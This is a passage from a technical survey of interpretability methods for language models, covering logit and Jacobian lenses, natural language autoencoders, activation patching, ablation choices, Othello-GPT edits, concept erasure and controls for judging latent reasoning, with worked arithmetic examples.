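Averaging over the thousand prompts nearly eliminates effects that a concept has only in particular contexts. For example, strengthening "spider" in the activations makes "8" more likely when the question is about legs, but few of the prompts ask about legs. The average mainly reflects the general tendency of a spider representation to make the model say "spider", now or later. The tuned lens, an older method, instead trains a translation for each layer to match the model's final output. Anthropic's researchers found that it tends to show the answer rather than the unspoken step before it.

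*J-Space* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two main lenses on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", using a Gemma model with 34 layers. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" appears at layer 29. With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24, before words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it. This is only one prompt, but it shows how much the apparent timing of a step can depend on the lens.

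The lens has one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it can show only concepts that fit into one token. "Prompt injection" comes out as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends the readout by deriving a direction for a whole phrase from its text. Even then, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the concepts are related. In roughly the first third of the layers, the lists are mostly noise, and Anthropic's researchers don't know whether those layers lack such content or the lens fails to read it.

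The average is also only a linear approximation to what the later layers do. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) analyses the approximation's bias and concludes that the readout amounts to predictions about a few concepts over a short stretch of upcoming text.

### Descriptions in sentences

Natural language autoencoders produce whole sentences instead of word lists. In the version that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, a language model called the verbaliser receives one activation vector and writes a description of it. A second model, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to reproduce the vector. The researchers train both to make the copy as close as possible to the original, and measure success as

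variance explained = 1 − (average squared error of the copy) / (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

The systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where always guessing the mean activation scores 0 and a perfect copy scores 1. Unlike a linear probe, the verbaliser could in principle pick up information that no weighted sum can extract, and it doesn't require researchers to decide in advance what to look for.

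A good score shows that the text contains enough information to rebuild the vector. Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that text can do this without describing the vector correctly. A shelf mark can likewise identify a library book without describing its contents. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a result of this kind by Slava Chalnev, who invented the method independently. Chalnev's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes classified the same activations better.

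The most direct evidence comes from *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a project from the MATS research programme in summer 2026. Both models first learn from descriptions that Claude writes, and the project had Claude write false ones. After full training on Qwen2.5-7B activations, the autoencoder that started with false descriptions explained 0.68 of the variance, against 0.70 for one that started normally, although a judge model rated 99.3% of its claims implausible. Only 7.6% of the normal autoencoder's claims were rated plausible. One likely reason the two variance scores were so close is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word carries much of the information needed to reconstruct the activation.

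Qwen2.5-7B is a small model, and the descriptions from Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 were much more accurate. Of its claims about a text, 64% of those about the theme were true, and 24% of those about details. Its reconstruction score was lower, at 0.61. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to look for recurring themes and check them by other means. They did this when Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, and the team later found faulty training data that explained the behaviour.

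### What follows from a readout, or from its absence

Suppose a linear probe recovers the sum from layer 12 onwards, on pairs it never saw, and far more accurately than on random networks. Training has then made the sum available at that token and layer for problems of the kind tested. The network may still not have added the numbers. Trained attention could have copied a and b to the "=" token, which random attention would do badly, and the probe could have added them. One way to rule this out is to probe for a and b separately. If the sum is easy to recover but even flexible probes can't recover the two digits, the probe can't be adding copies. If the digits can be recovered too, this test can't determine whether the network or the probe did the addition.

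Evidence that the network computed the sum would not show that it used the sum to produce the output. In one experiment in *Verbalizable Representations*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about an old painting while silently working out 3² − 2. Partway through the word "crookedly", the Jacobian lens showed "nine" and, in later layers, "seven". The readout was correct, but copying the sentence required neither number. The Jacobian lens has this limit even though it is built from causal effects, because those effects are averaged over other prompts. The evidence that the model used "spider" comes from swapping it with "ant", which changed the answer.

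A failed readout is weak evidence that a value is absent. The value may be at another token or layer, or in a form that weighted sums can't extract, or the probe may have been trained on too little data. A lens can also miss a concept that has no single-token name, or one that the model represents in a form it isn't about to put into words. When Sonnet had to continue a story set in the past, "past" never appeared among the top words of the Jacobian lens, yet the model used the correct tense. "Past" did appear when Sonnet was asked when the events took place.

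A probe's failure tells us more if the same probe, with the same amount of data, can recover something that must be there, such as the digits themselves, and if more flexible probes also fail at the other tokens and layers. Even then, the failure is evidence only against the intermediate value the researcher looked for, such as the running order of the five cups. The network may compute other intermediate values instead.

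## Changing hidden states: patching and targeted edits

Patching can test whether a network's answer depends on the 5 that a probe recovers. The method, also called an interchange intervention, copies activations from one run into another and compares the outputs.

### The patching procedure

Suppose a network answers "(2 + 3) × 4 =" with 20, and a probe recovers the sum, 5, from the layer 12 vector at the closing bracket. This position is convenient because each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the vector there can't depend on the 4. The experiment has four steps.

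1. Run the network on the clean prompt, "(2 + 3) × 4 =", and record the output, 20.
2. Run it on a donor prompt, "(1 + 6) × 2 =", which gives 14, and save the layer-12 vector at the closing bracket.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but overwrite the layer-12 vector at the bracket with the saved one. The remaining layers compute as usual.
4. Compare the new output with the prediction.

If the later layers take the sum from this vector, they now multiply 7 by 4 and output 28, an answer that neither original run gave. An output of 20 would suggest that the network doesn't rely on this vector, or that it also has the sum somewhere else. An output of 17, or a stray word, would show only that the patch disrupted the computation, possibly in a way unrelated to the sum. Patching the last layer at the equals sign would give 14, because that vector already holds the donor's answer. Neither damage nor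 a copied answer would normally produce 28, because the network has to combine the donor's sum with the 4 in its own prompt to get it.

A single patched run could output 28 by chance, so researchers repeat the test on many pairs of inputs. The share of patched runs that give the predicted answer is called the interchange intervention accuracy. This measure comes from causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network.

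Even with a perfect score, the vector might hold copies of 1 and 6 that later layers add. Probing for the two digits separately can help rule this out.

### Measuring how much of the answer comes back

Outputs often change only partly, so researchers need a scale. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* uses the indirect effect, so called because it measures the influence that passes through the patched activation:

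IE = 1 − KL(patched) / KL(corrupted)

The corrupted run uses a partner prompt with a different answer, and the patched run inserts a clean activation into it. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a run's output probabilities Q are from the clean run's probabilities P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The sum runs over all tokens x. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that P favours. The paper averages it over the tokens of the answer. An IE of 1 means the patch completely restores the clean output, 0 means no recovery, and a negative value means the patch moves the output further from the clean one.

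In this invented example, the clean prompt is (2 + 3) × 4 and the corrupted one is (1 + 6) × 4:

| Output | Clean | Corrupted | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| 28 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Treating "anything else" as a single outcome gives

KL(corrupted) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.05) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.90) + 0 ≈ 2.46

KL(patched) = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.60) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.35) + 0 ≈ 0.27

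IE ≈ 1 − 0.27/2.46 ≈ 0.89

The corrupted prompt has to keep the 4. If we used the earlier donor, (1 + 6) × 2, as the corrupted prompt, restoring the 5 would give 5 × 2 = 10. The IE measures only a return to 20, so it would be near 0 even if the network used the sum perfectly.

### Restoring an answer and breaking it

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Denoising inserts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the original behaviour. Noising inserts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the behaviour. The experiment that produced 28 used noising, and the IE example used denoising.

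Noising and denoising can disagree about which components matter. To answer 20, the network needs both the right sum, 5, and the right multiplier, 4. In a corrupted run on (1 + 6) × 2, restoring only the sum gives 10 and restoring only the multiplier gives 28, so denoising one at a time never brings back the 20. Noising either one in the clean run breaks the answer. The reverse happens if either of two components is enough to supply "spider" in the question about legs. Replacing one component's activation with its activation from an unrelated sentence leaves the answer at 8, so noising one at a time misses both. Denoising finds each of them, because restoring either one brings back the 8. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first case an AND gate and the second an OR gate.

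Denoising also favours late activations. The last layer's vector at the equals sign depends on everything before it, so restoring it always brings back the 20, whether or not the network ever formed a 5. Noising can underestimate a component's importance because some networks have backup components that take over when the usual one fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving only 30% of the original component's effect visible.

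"Sufficient" and "necessary" therefore apply only to the prompts and replacement tested. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that an average change in output shows only that an activation is one way to control the behaviour. Other ways may work equally well, and the answer to a given prompt might have been the same without that activation. The paper recommends testing both directions as a practical step towards addressing these limits.

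### Othello-GPT

The best-known early demonstration that edits can confirm a probe used the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips any opposing discs trapped in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games made of random legal moves. It received only the list of squares played, not the rules or the board. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time. When the researchers excluded from training all games that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, the error rate was still only 0.02%, so the network can't have been reproducing whole memorized games.

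A probe with one hidden layer recovered the contents of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, against about 26% on an untrained network. The team then chose a square and adjusted the activations by gradient descent until the probe's output for that square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. They did this at the latest move's position in five successive layers, because later layers could otherwise recompute the original board from activations that the edit had not changed.

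Flipping a disc changes which moves are legal, so we can predict the specific set of moves the network should output after the edit, much as we can predict 28 from the patched sum. The researchers compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the network's top N predictions and counted the wrong and missing moves. The average fell from 2.68 errors without the edit to 0.12 with it. On boards that no legal game can reach, it fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No training game could have contained those boards, so memorising which moves go with which boards is a poor explanation for the result.

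Linear probes had failed to recover the board, with errors above 20%, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe might have computed the board rather than read it from the hidden states. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because of the labels. A linear probe for black, white and empty reached about 75% accuracy, but one for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6%. Black is "mine" on odd moves and "yours" on even ones, so converting between the two labelings involves the same kind of parity calculation that a linear probe cannot do when it has only separate copies of two bits.

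The linear form made editing much simpler:

new vector = old vector + α × direction for "mine"

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Adding such a direction at every layer cut the errors from 2.72 to 0.10 when flipping discs, and the "empty" direction cut them from 2.73 to 0.02 when erasing discs.

In the second half of a game, OthelloGPT probably uses its board representation alongside some simpler route to the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues found that the correct moves often became readable in an earlier layer than the complete board in these positions. Edits to the board representation still worked there, with 0.112 errors on average. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes this line of work as a two-step procedure in which the network updates the board and then derives the legal moves, which seems too simple for this part of the game.

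The network also builds and uses the board over several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares the board to scratch paper that many layers write on and read, which explains why controlling it can require edits at more than one layer. *MetaOthello* (2026) repeated the edits on networks trained on several versions of the rules, and found that a probe from one version could be used to edit boards in another with comparable accuracy. The paper also warns that editing every layer may change more than intended. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) report finding the board layout in seven language models trained on Othello, though their evidence comes from readouts rather than edits.

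### Edits that open a new route

A whole vector carries much more than a sum or the colour of one disc, so researchers often patch along a single direction, replacing only the vector's coordinate on that direction with the donor's. Distributed alignment search can find such a direction by adjusting it until the patch has the desired effect on the output. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can produce that effect through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

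Their example is a network with three hidden units that simply returns its input x:

hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The signal travels through the third unit. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second could have one but is always 0 in normal runs. Patching from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction that weights the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as it would if the direction carried the input. But the difference between the runs along this direction came entirely from the first unit, and the patch transferred half of it to the second unit, which can affect the output.

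Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2, using unfinished sentences such as "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave some milk to", which should end in "Mary". They searched one feed-forward block for a direction that encodes which name comes first. Patching along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, where 100% would mean no preference. Patching the entire block increased the preference slightly, by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that the block's output weights map to zero, the reduction fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream passed the same test, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%.

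In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend distributed alignment search and reject the word "illusion". They point out that the removal test also rejects the toy network's third unit, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of a change to that unit lies along a direction that the output weights cancel, and removing this part lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8.

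That figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, it gives 5 again, but so does what remains of the illusory direction. The toy network outputs a single number, so all directions that affect the output become the same once the parts that don't affect it are removed. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. GPT-2's feed-forward block outputs 768 numbers, so directions there can remain different after the same removal.

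Wu and colleagues also note that the 46.7% patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, and conclude that the search had found nothing relevant. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their original paper that a consistent shift of about half is substantial, because several components often contribute to the same task. Even if the shift is substantial, when patching one direction has an effect and patching the whole block has none, there is good reason to suspect that the patch has separated parts that normally cancel.

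The reply's most useful criticism is of a second experiment, on factual recall. Makelov and colleagues fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. A direction fitted this way may only make the model return the donor's answer. Wu and colleagues recommend fitting on many examples and testing on others. In the arithmetic case, predicting 28 also guards against this problem, because returning the donor's answer would give 14.

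### Hidden states the network would not produce

Combining parts of two vectors that a network produces can create one unlike any it produces naturally. Suppose the natural vectors have two coordinates and fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested three common editing methods and found that all of them moved vectors away from their natural distribution.

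This may be harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but the same paper constructs a network in which they don't. The network adds up three units and outputs A if the total is above zero. Natural A inputs activate the first or second unit, never the third. The edit adds the average difference between A and B vectors to a B vector, and the output changes to A as predicted. For one of the two B inputs, however, the total rises above zero only because the third unit becomes active. The result appears to confirm the hypothesis, even though natural A inputs never produce the output this way. In an extended version of the network, the same edit gives A in one context and a third output, C, in another.

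As a remedy, Grant and colleagues propose adding a penalty, called the counterfactual latent loss, to the search for a direction. If an edit should produce a sum of 7 with a multiplier of 4, the target is an average of real vectors from prompts such as (1 + 6) × 4 and (3 + 4) × 4. The penalty grows as the edited vector moves away from this target. On a language model with seven billion parameters, a small penalty brought the edited vectors closer to natural ones without reducing interchange accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, a version of the loss reduced the distance between the distributions of edited and natural vectors from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions transferred better to classes left out of the search.

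A smaller distance doesn't guarantee that the edit avoids hidden routes, and Grant and colleagues have no general method for separating harmful differences from harmless ones. They advise researchers to report how far an edit moves the vectors and to repeat the edit in other contexts. Precise predictions also make an accidental route a less likely explanation. Othello's unreachable boards are unnatural by design, but an accidental route would have had to produce almost exactly the right set of moves on 1,000 of them.

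### Choosing donors, metrics and positions

A patch can only reveal activations that respond to the difference between the two prompts. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in", Heimersheim and Nanda suggest a donor prompt about the Louvre to find where the model handles the landmark, and an Italian version of the sentence to find where it represents the language. They recommend small differences between prompts when exploring, and a wide range of prompts when checking a finished hypothesis.

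Real prompts make better donors than random noise. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared swapping a name with adding noise to its vector in the "Mary and John" task. Certain attention heads (units that each fetch information separately) normally put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. After a swap, the heads showed the same pattern with the names reversed, but after noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Noise therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information. Setting activations to zero, a form of ablation, is off-distribution by construction, according to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying models that score answers. The library offers zeroing for when no suitable pair of prompts is available.

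The choice of metric can change the result considerably. In the invented example, the IE was 0.89, but the probability of 20 recovered only 65% of what it had lost. The logit difference, which compares the scores of 20 and 28 before softmax, recovered 59%. Zhang and Nanda prefer the logit difference because probability can miss components that make the right answer less likely. If corruption has already reduced that answer's probability to 0.03, such a component can hardly lower it further. However, a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's score, which the logit difference can register as a recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the individual scores and using several metrics.

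The two prompts' tokens also need to line up. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes pairs with different numbers of tokens, then patches the positions where the tokens differ separately from the rest. Zhang and Nanda recommend starting by patching one layer at a time. When they patched several neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL together, the peak effect was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the effects from patching each layer separately, so a strong result for a group doesn't show that any one layer is responsible.

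Editing latent thoughts requires another precaution, because each thought affects those that follow. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces one thought and recomputes all the later ones from it. Otherwise, the old later thoughts could still carry the original value to the answer. The paper then measures the KL divergence between the edited and original outputs at each later step, which shows where the change has an effect. For filler tokens, the corresponding edit transplants the stored keys and values at the filler positions.

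## Removing hidden states and choosing fair comparisons

Patching replaces an intermediate value in a network with a different one, while ablation removes it. Because the later layers still need input, a researcher who ablates a value has to put other numbers in its place, and those numbers can disrupt the network more than the loss of the value does.

### What to put in place of a removed state

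Suppose one vector in the (2 + 3) × 4 network carries the sum. To ablate it, we replace it with a vector that contains no information about this particular 2 and 3. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) proposes a method called optimal ablation and compares it with the usual options.

| Ablation | Replacement | What it tests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | All zeros | Whether the network needs this output at all | Overstates the effect if later layers never normally receive zeros |
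| Mean | The average vector over many prompts | Whether the network needs the part that varies between prompts | Overstates if the average resembles a real value; understates by keeping what all prompts share |
| Resample | The vector from a random other prompt | Whether the answer survives an unrelated but natural value | Overstates by supplying a wrong value; understates if the donor has the right one |
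| Optimal | The constant vector that does the least harm | How well the other components can do without this information | Understates if one constant suits most test prompts |

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model, even though it seems neutral. According to *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zeroing an irrelevant component can also disturb later components that matter, because all components share the residual stream.

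Replacing the hidden state with the mean has a different problem. Two digits from 1 to 9 add up to 10 on average, so if the network arranges its sums along a line, the average vector is the vector for 10, and the network outputs 40. Li and Janson call this spoofing, as opposed to deletion, because the replacement supplies false information. Resampling also spoofs, and in about 7% of cases the random donor has the same sum, so nothing changes.

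Optimal ablation replaces a component's output with the constant that keeps the model's outputs closest to those of the full model. No other replacement that ignores the input can do better, so any extra damage from the other three methods must come from spoofing. Li and Janson tested this on GPT-2 with the "Mary and John" sentences. For the median component, optimal ablation did only 11.1% as much damage as zeroing, 33.0% as much as using the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. Most of the damage the other methods measured for a typical component therefore came from the replacement. The test prompts still have to vary, because if nine in ten began with 2 + 3, a constant 5 would preserve nine in ten answers.

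### Flip rates and early stopping

Li and colleagues set one latent thought to zero and count how many answers change:

flip rate at step t = questions whose answer changes when step t is zeroed / all questions

A flip rate measures how often the new answer differs from the model's own earlier answer, which may have been wrong. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and zeroing a step makes ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right. The flip rate is 20%, but accuracy stays at 60%. A flip is also weak evidence of what the step contained. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) swaps states between prompts and separately counts how many answers change and how many become the donor prompt's answer. In one of its swaps, 91.0% of answers changed but only 71.5% matched the donor's.

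Early stopping cuts off all latent steps after a chosen point. The researcher inserts the marker that ends latent reasoning, so the model has to answer immediately. Suppose a model's answers after zero to six steps are 12, 14, 20, 16, 20, 20 and 20. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, would record a first match at two steps, when the final answer first appears, and a stable match at four, when it stops changing. If the final answer is already stable at zero steps, the model doesn't need latent steps for that question. They recommend checking this before interpreting what the steps contain.

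Li and colleagues instead record the earliest step at which the model answers each question correctly, then plot the share of questions solved by each step. The curve can never fall, because a question still counts as solved if the model later switches to a wrong answer. Lucky guesses also accumulate, so a model that made a new random guess between two options at each of six stopping points would be credited with solving 98% of the questions.

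### Erasing one kind of information

Ablating a whole vector removes all the information in it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tried to erase only one property. They trained a linear probe for the property, removed the directions it used from every vector, and trained another probe on what was left. They repeated this until the probes did no better than always choosing the most common label. Then they ran the rest of the network on the edited vectors to see whether it performed worse.

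A probe on BERT could identify where phrases begin with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% from always guessing the most common label. Erasing this information barely changed BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing information about broad parts of speech, such as noun and verb, reduced that accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no relation to how much erasure reduced word-prediction accuracy.

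Any large edit might lower accuracy, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of directions at random. For parts of speech, accuracy stayed at 89.7% after the random removal, which suggests that the specific directions mattered. The evidence was much weaker for grammatical relations, such as subject and object. Erasing them removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions and reduced accuracy to 7.1%, but removing 738 random directions also reduced it to 12.3%.

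Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*. Removing random directions did more damage than the original erasure method for two of three properties. They then used mean projection, which removes only one direction per label, or 41 for grammatical relations. Accuracy fell to 79.5% when they removed those directions, compared with 94.0% when they removed 41 random ones. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but far less than the original drop to 7.1% suggested.

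They had similar success with LEACE, which makes the mean vector the same for every label while changing the vectors as little as possible. The method is based on a theorem, proved in *LEACE* (2023), that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if these means are equal.

Even this doesn't isolate a computed sum. Suppose the vector holds only copies of the digits a and b. Equalising the means for every possible sum removes a + b and leaves a − b. A network that would have added the digits in a later layer now fails, although it had not yet computed the sum. The erasure is also incomplete, because a − b is odd exactly when a + b is odd, so a nonlinear predictor can still tell odd sums from even ones. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore tests its erasures against nonlinear predictors too. Some methods try to block such predictors, but *Principled Nonlinear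 Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier methods of this kind as often incomplete, with limited guarantees.

### When removal does no harm

A network may compensate when part of it is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter language model while it completed factual statements. In their examples, when they ablated one layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than usual, partly making up for the loss. This surprised them because the model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and so encourages backups.

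Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for individual attention heads:

self-repair = change in the right token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes on ordinary text, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction.

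Self-repair can happen without a backup component. Before scoring the tokens, a transformer divides its final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the transformer divides by a smaller number, which magnifies what remains. According to Rushing and Nanda, this effect may account for 30% of self-repair.

If ablating a component does no harm, the network can work without it but may still use it when it is there. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* applies the same reasoning to latent thoughts, since a model that answers correctly without them may have switched to another circuit. To test whether latent thoughts have an influence when present, researchers have to change the content of the thoughts rather than remove them.

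### When removal does harm

Suppose zeroing the sum vector makes the network answer "the" instead of 20. Accuracy has collapsed, but perhaps only because the network lost the information that a number should come next. Testing the edited network on unrelated tasks helps separate a specific effect from general damage, as does removing an equally large piece of another vector.

The errors can also help identify what was damaged. If the network still produces multiples of 4 but uses the wrong sum, the damage is probably specific to the sum. When measuring the effect of patching, *Observable Patterns* leaves out the fixed opening of each answer, such as "The answer is:", so that changes in formatting don't count as changes in reasoning.

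### What a gain has to be compared with

Ablation tests a model after training, so attributing a higher score to latent steps also requires matched controls. Models with latent thoughts are often trained on worked solutions, while the direct-answer baseline is not. Dilgren and Wiegreffe note that some are also trained for more passes over the data than the models they are compared with.

| Possible cause of the gain | Comparison that tests it |
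|---|---|
| Worked solutions in the training data | Train the baseline on the same solutions |
| A staged curriculum or longer training | Use the same stages and number of passes without latent steps |
| Extra token positions | Add the same number of filler tokens |
| Feeding vectors back | Keep the curriculum and positions but remove the recurrence |
| More computation | Give the baseline the same budget, for example to make several attempts |

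One control in *Observable Patterns*, called pause-as-thought, matches Coconut's curriculum and number of positions but puts learned tokens where Coconut feeds its vectors back. If this control scores as well as Coconut, the recurrence can't explain the gain. If it scores worse, the cause could be the content of the vectors or the extra serial depth. In a 12-layer model, six latent thoughts create a chain of 84 layers, but the six learned tokens pass through the same 12 layers in parallel.

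Latent thoughts sometimes outperform a pause-token control. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026), replacing latent thoughts with pause tokens throughout training lowered the performance of a three-billion-parameter model by 11.3%.

The cleanest way to match training is to use a single model. Dilgren and Wiegreffe train one model to answer directly, after written steps or after latent steps, a design they adopt from *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?* by Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues. The three modes share weights, so they have had the same data and training time. On school maths, CODI had shown a 24.7-point advantage over a separately trained direct-answer model, but most or all of it disappeared under this design.

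The comparison measures what latent steps add when the model answers, but not what they contributed during training. Learning to use them may have improved the shared weights, and therefore the direct answers too. The modes might also interfere with one another, so that the model performs worse in each than a model trained for that mode alone.

### An invented example

Suppose a latent model solves 62% of 500 test problems, and a separate model trained only on questions and final answers solves 42%. A third model, trained on the full data to answer with or without latent steps, scores 62% with them and 60% without. The invented counts below show how many problems only one side of each comparison got right.

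| Comparison | Only latent right | Only direct right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained models | 130 | 30 | 20 points |
| One model, two modes | 40 | 30 | 2 points |

McNemar's test, which *Observable Patterns* uses for its paired comparisons, counts only the problems that exactly one side got right. If latent steps made no difference, each of these problems would be equally likely to favour either side. With 70 such problems, a split at least as uneven as 40 to 30 would then happen about 28% of the time, so the two-point gain could easily be chance. It could also be real, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.3 to 5.3 points.

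A split of 130 to 30 would almost never happen by chance, so there is a difference between the separately trained models. But the test doesn't show whether latent steps or training data caused it. The test also doesn't measure variation between training runs. Another run could shift the scores by a few points, so the researchers should repeat the training as well as the test.

### Separating text, hidden states and computation

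Written reasoning usually changes three things at once: the meaning of the written steps, the model's hidden states, and the amount of computation. Wang proposes an experiment with six conditions to separate them. The first is a baseline. The second changes the meaning of the written steps, and the third is a control of equal length that lacks this meaning. The fourth makes a targeted edit to hidden states, and the fifth makes a sham edit that uses the same amount of computation. The sixth adds only computation. Researchers decide in advance which results would favour which explanation.

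Wang also concludes that hidden-state dynamics should be the default object of study for reasoning in language models. The paper's experiments give mixed support for this. With compute matched, methods that edit hidden states came first by 1.9 points on school maths. Methods based on written text came first by 2.3 points on multi-hop questions, where the set-up made a written search plan part of the task, and extra computation came first by 3.4 points on harder maths. The same type of method came first on each task for all three models tested, but the margins are small (3.4 points is 17 of the 500 harder maths problems) and the results tables have no error bars. The hidden-state methods mostly steer ordinary models by altering selected directions in their activations, so their success is not evidence that latent thoughts help.

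The ablation results are stronger evidence that particular hidden states matter. Removing the candidate states lowered accuracy on school maths by 8.6 points more than the strongest sham edit. However, the same test showed a 5.0-point effect on the multi-hop questions, where written text had the advantage. This is unsurprising because a model reads and writes its text through hidden states, so damaging them can lower accuracy whether or not the text is essential. The case for separating the three causes is strong, but the choice of default depends on which tasks one considers typical.

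## What makes a latent step part of the computation

Probing, swapping and ablating the same vector can give results that seem to conflict. In the network that computes (2 + 3) × 4, a probe might recover the 5, a swap might leave the answer at 20, and an ablation might make the answer wrong. To decide whether the 5 is a step in the calculation or a by-product of it, we have to specify which results a real step would produce.

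*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science developed in thinking about brains and turns them into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent the property. Harding takes the task as given, citing Cao's *Putting Representations to Use* (2022) for the point that tasks are easier to specify for trained networks than for animals. A latent step in a proposed algorithm should meet two more conditions. Changing it should change the answer as the algorithm predicts, and the network should produce it from the right inputs.

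### Why no single condition is enough

For information, Harding's test is a probe that succeeds on new examples. The probe's average loss, in bits, gives a lower bound:

information about the sum ≥ uncertainty about the sum − probe's average loss

With digits from 1 to 9, the uncertainty about a + b is about 3.9 bits, so a probe with an average loss of 0.4 bits shows that the vector carries at least 3.5 bits of information about the sum. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that even a transformer with random weights almost surely keeps different inputs distinguishable at every layer, if we ignore rounding. A flexible enough probe could therefore recover sums and products that the network never needs.

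To test for use, Harding proposes an edit that makes the property harder for every plausible probe to read and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. A probe is plausible if it could model how later layers read the vector, as a small linear probe might. If the network then does worse, it was using the information. As with LEACE, it is hard to leave the rest of the vector unchanged. In a network that multiplies out the bracket, erasing the sum, 5, also damages the separate digits, so the network gets the answer wrong even though no layer would have used the sum.

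This network still passes the swap test. If we give it the vector from (1 + 6) × 2, it computes 1 × 4 + 6 × 4 and outputs 28, the same output as the add-first algorithm. To distinguish the two algorithms, we can try replacing only the first digit. If the output is then (1 + 3) × 4 = 16, the vector holds separate digits.

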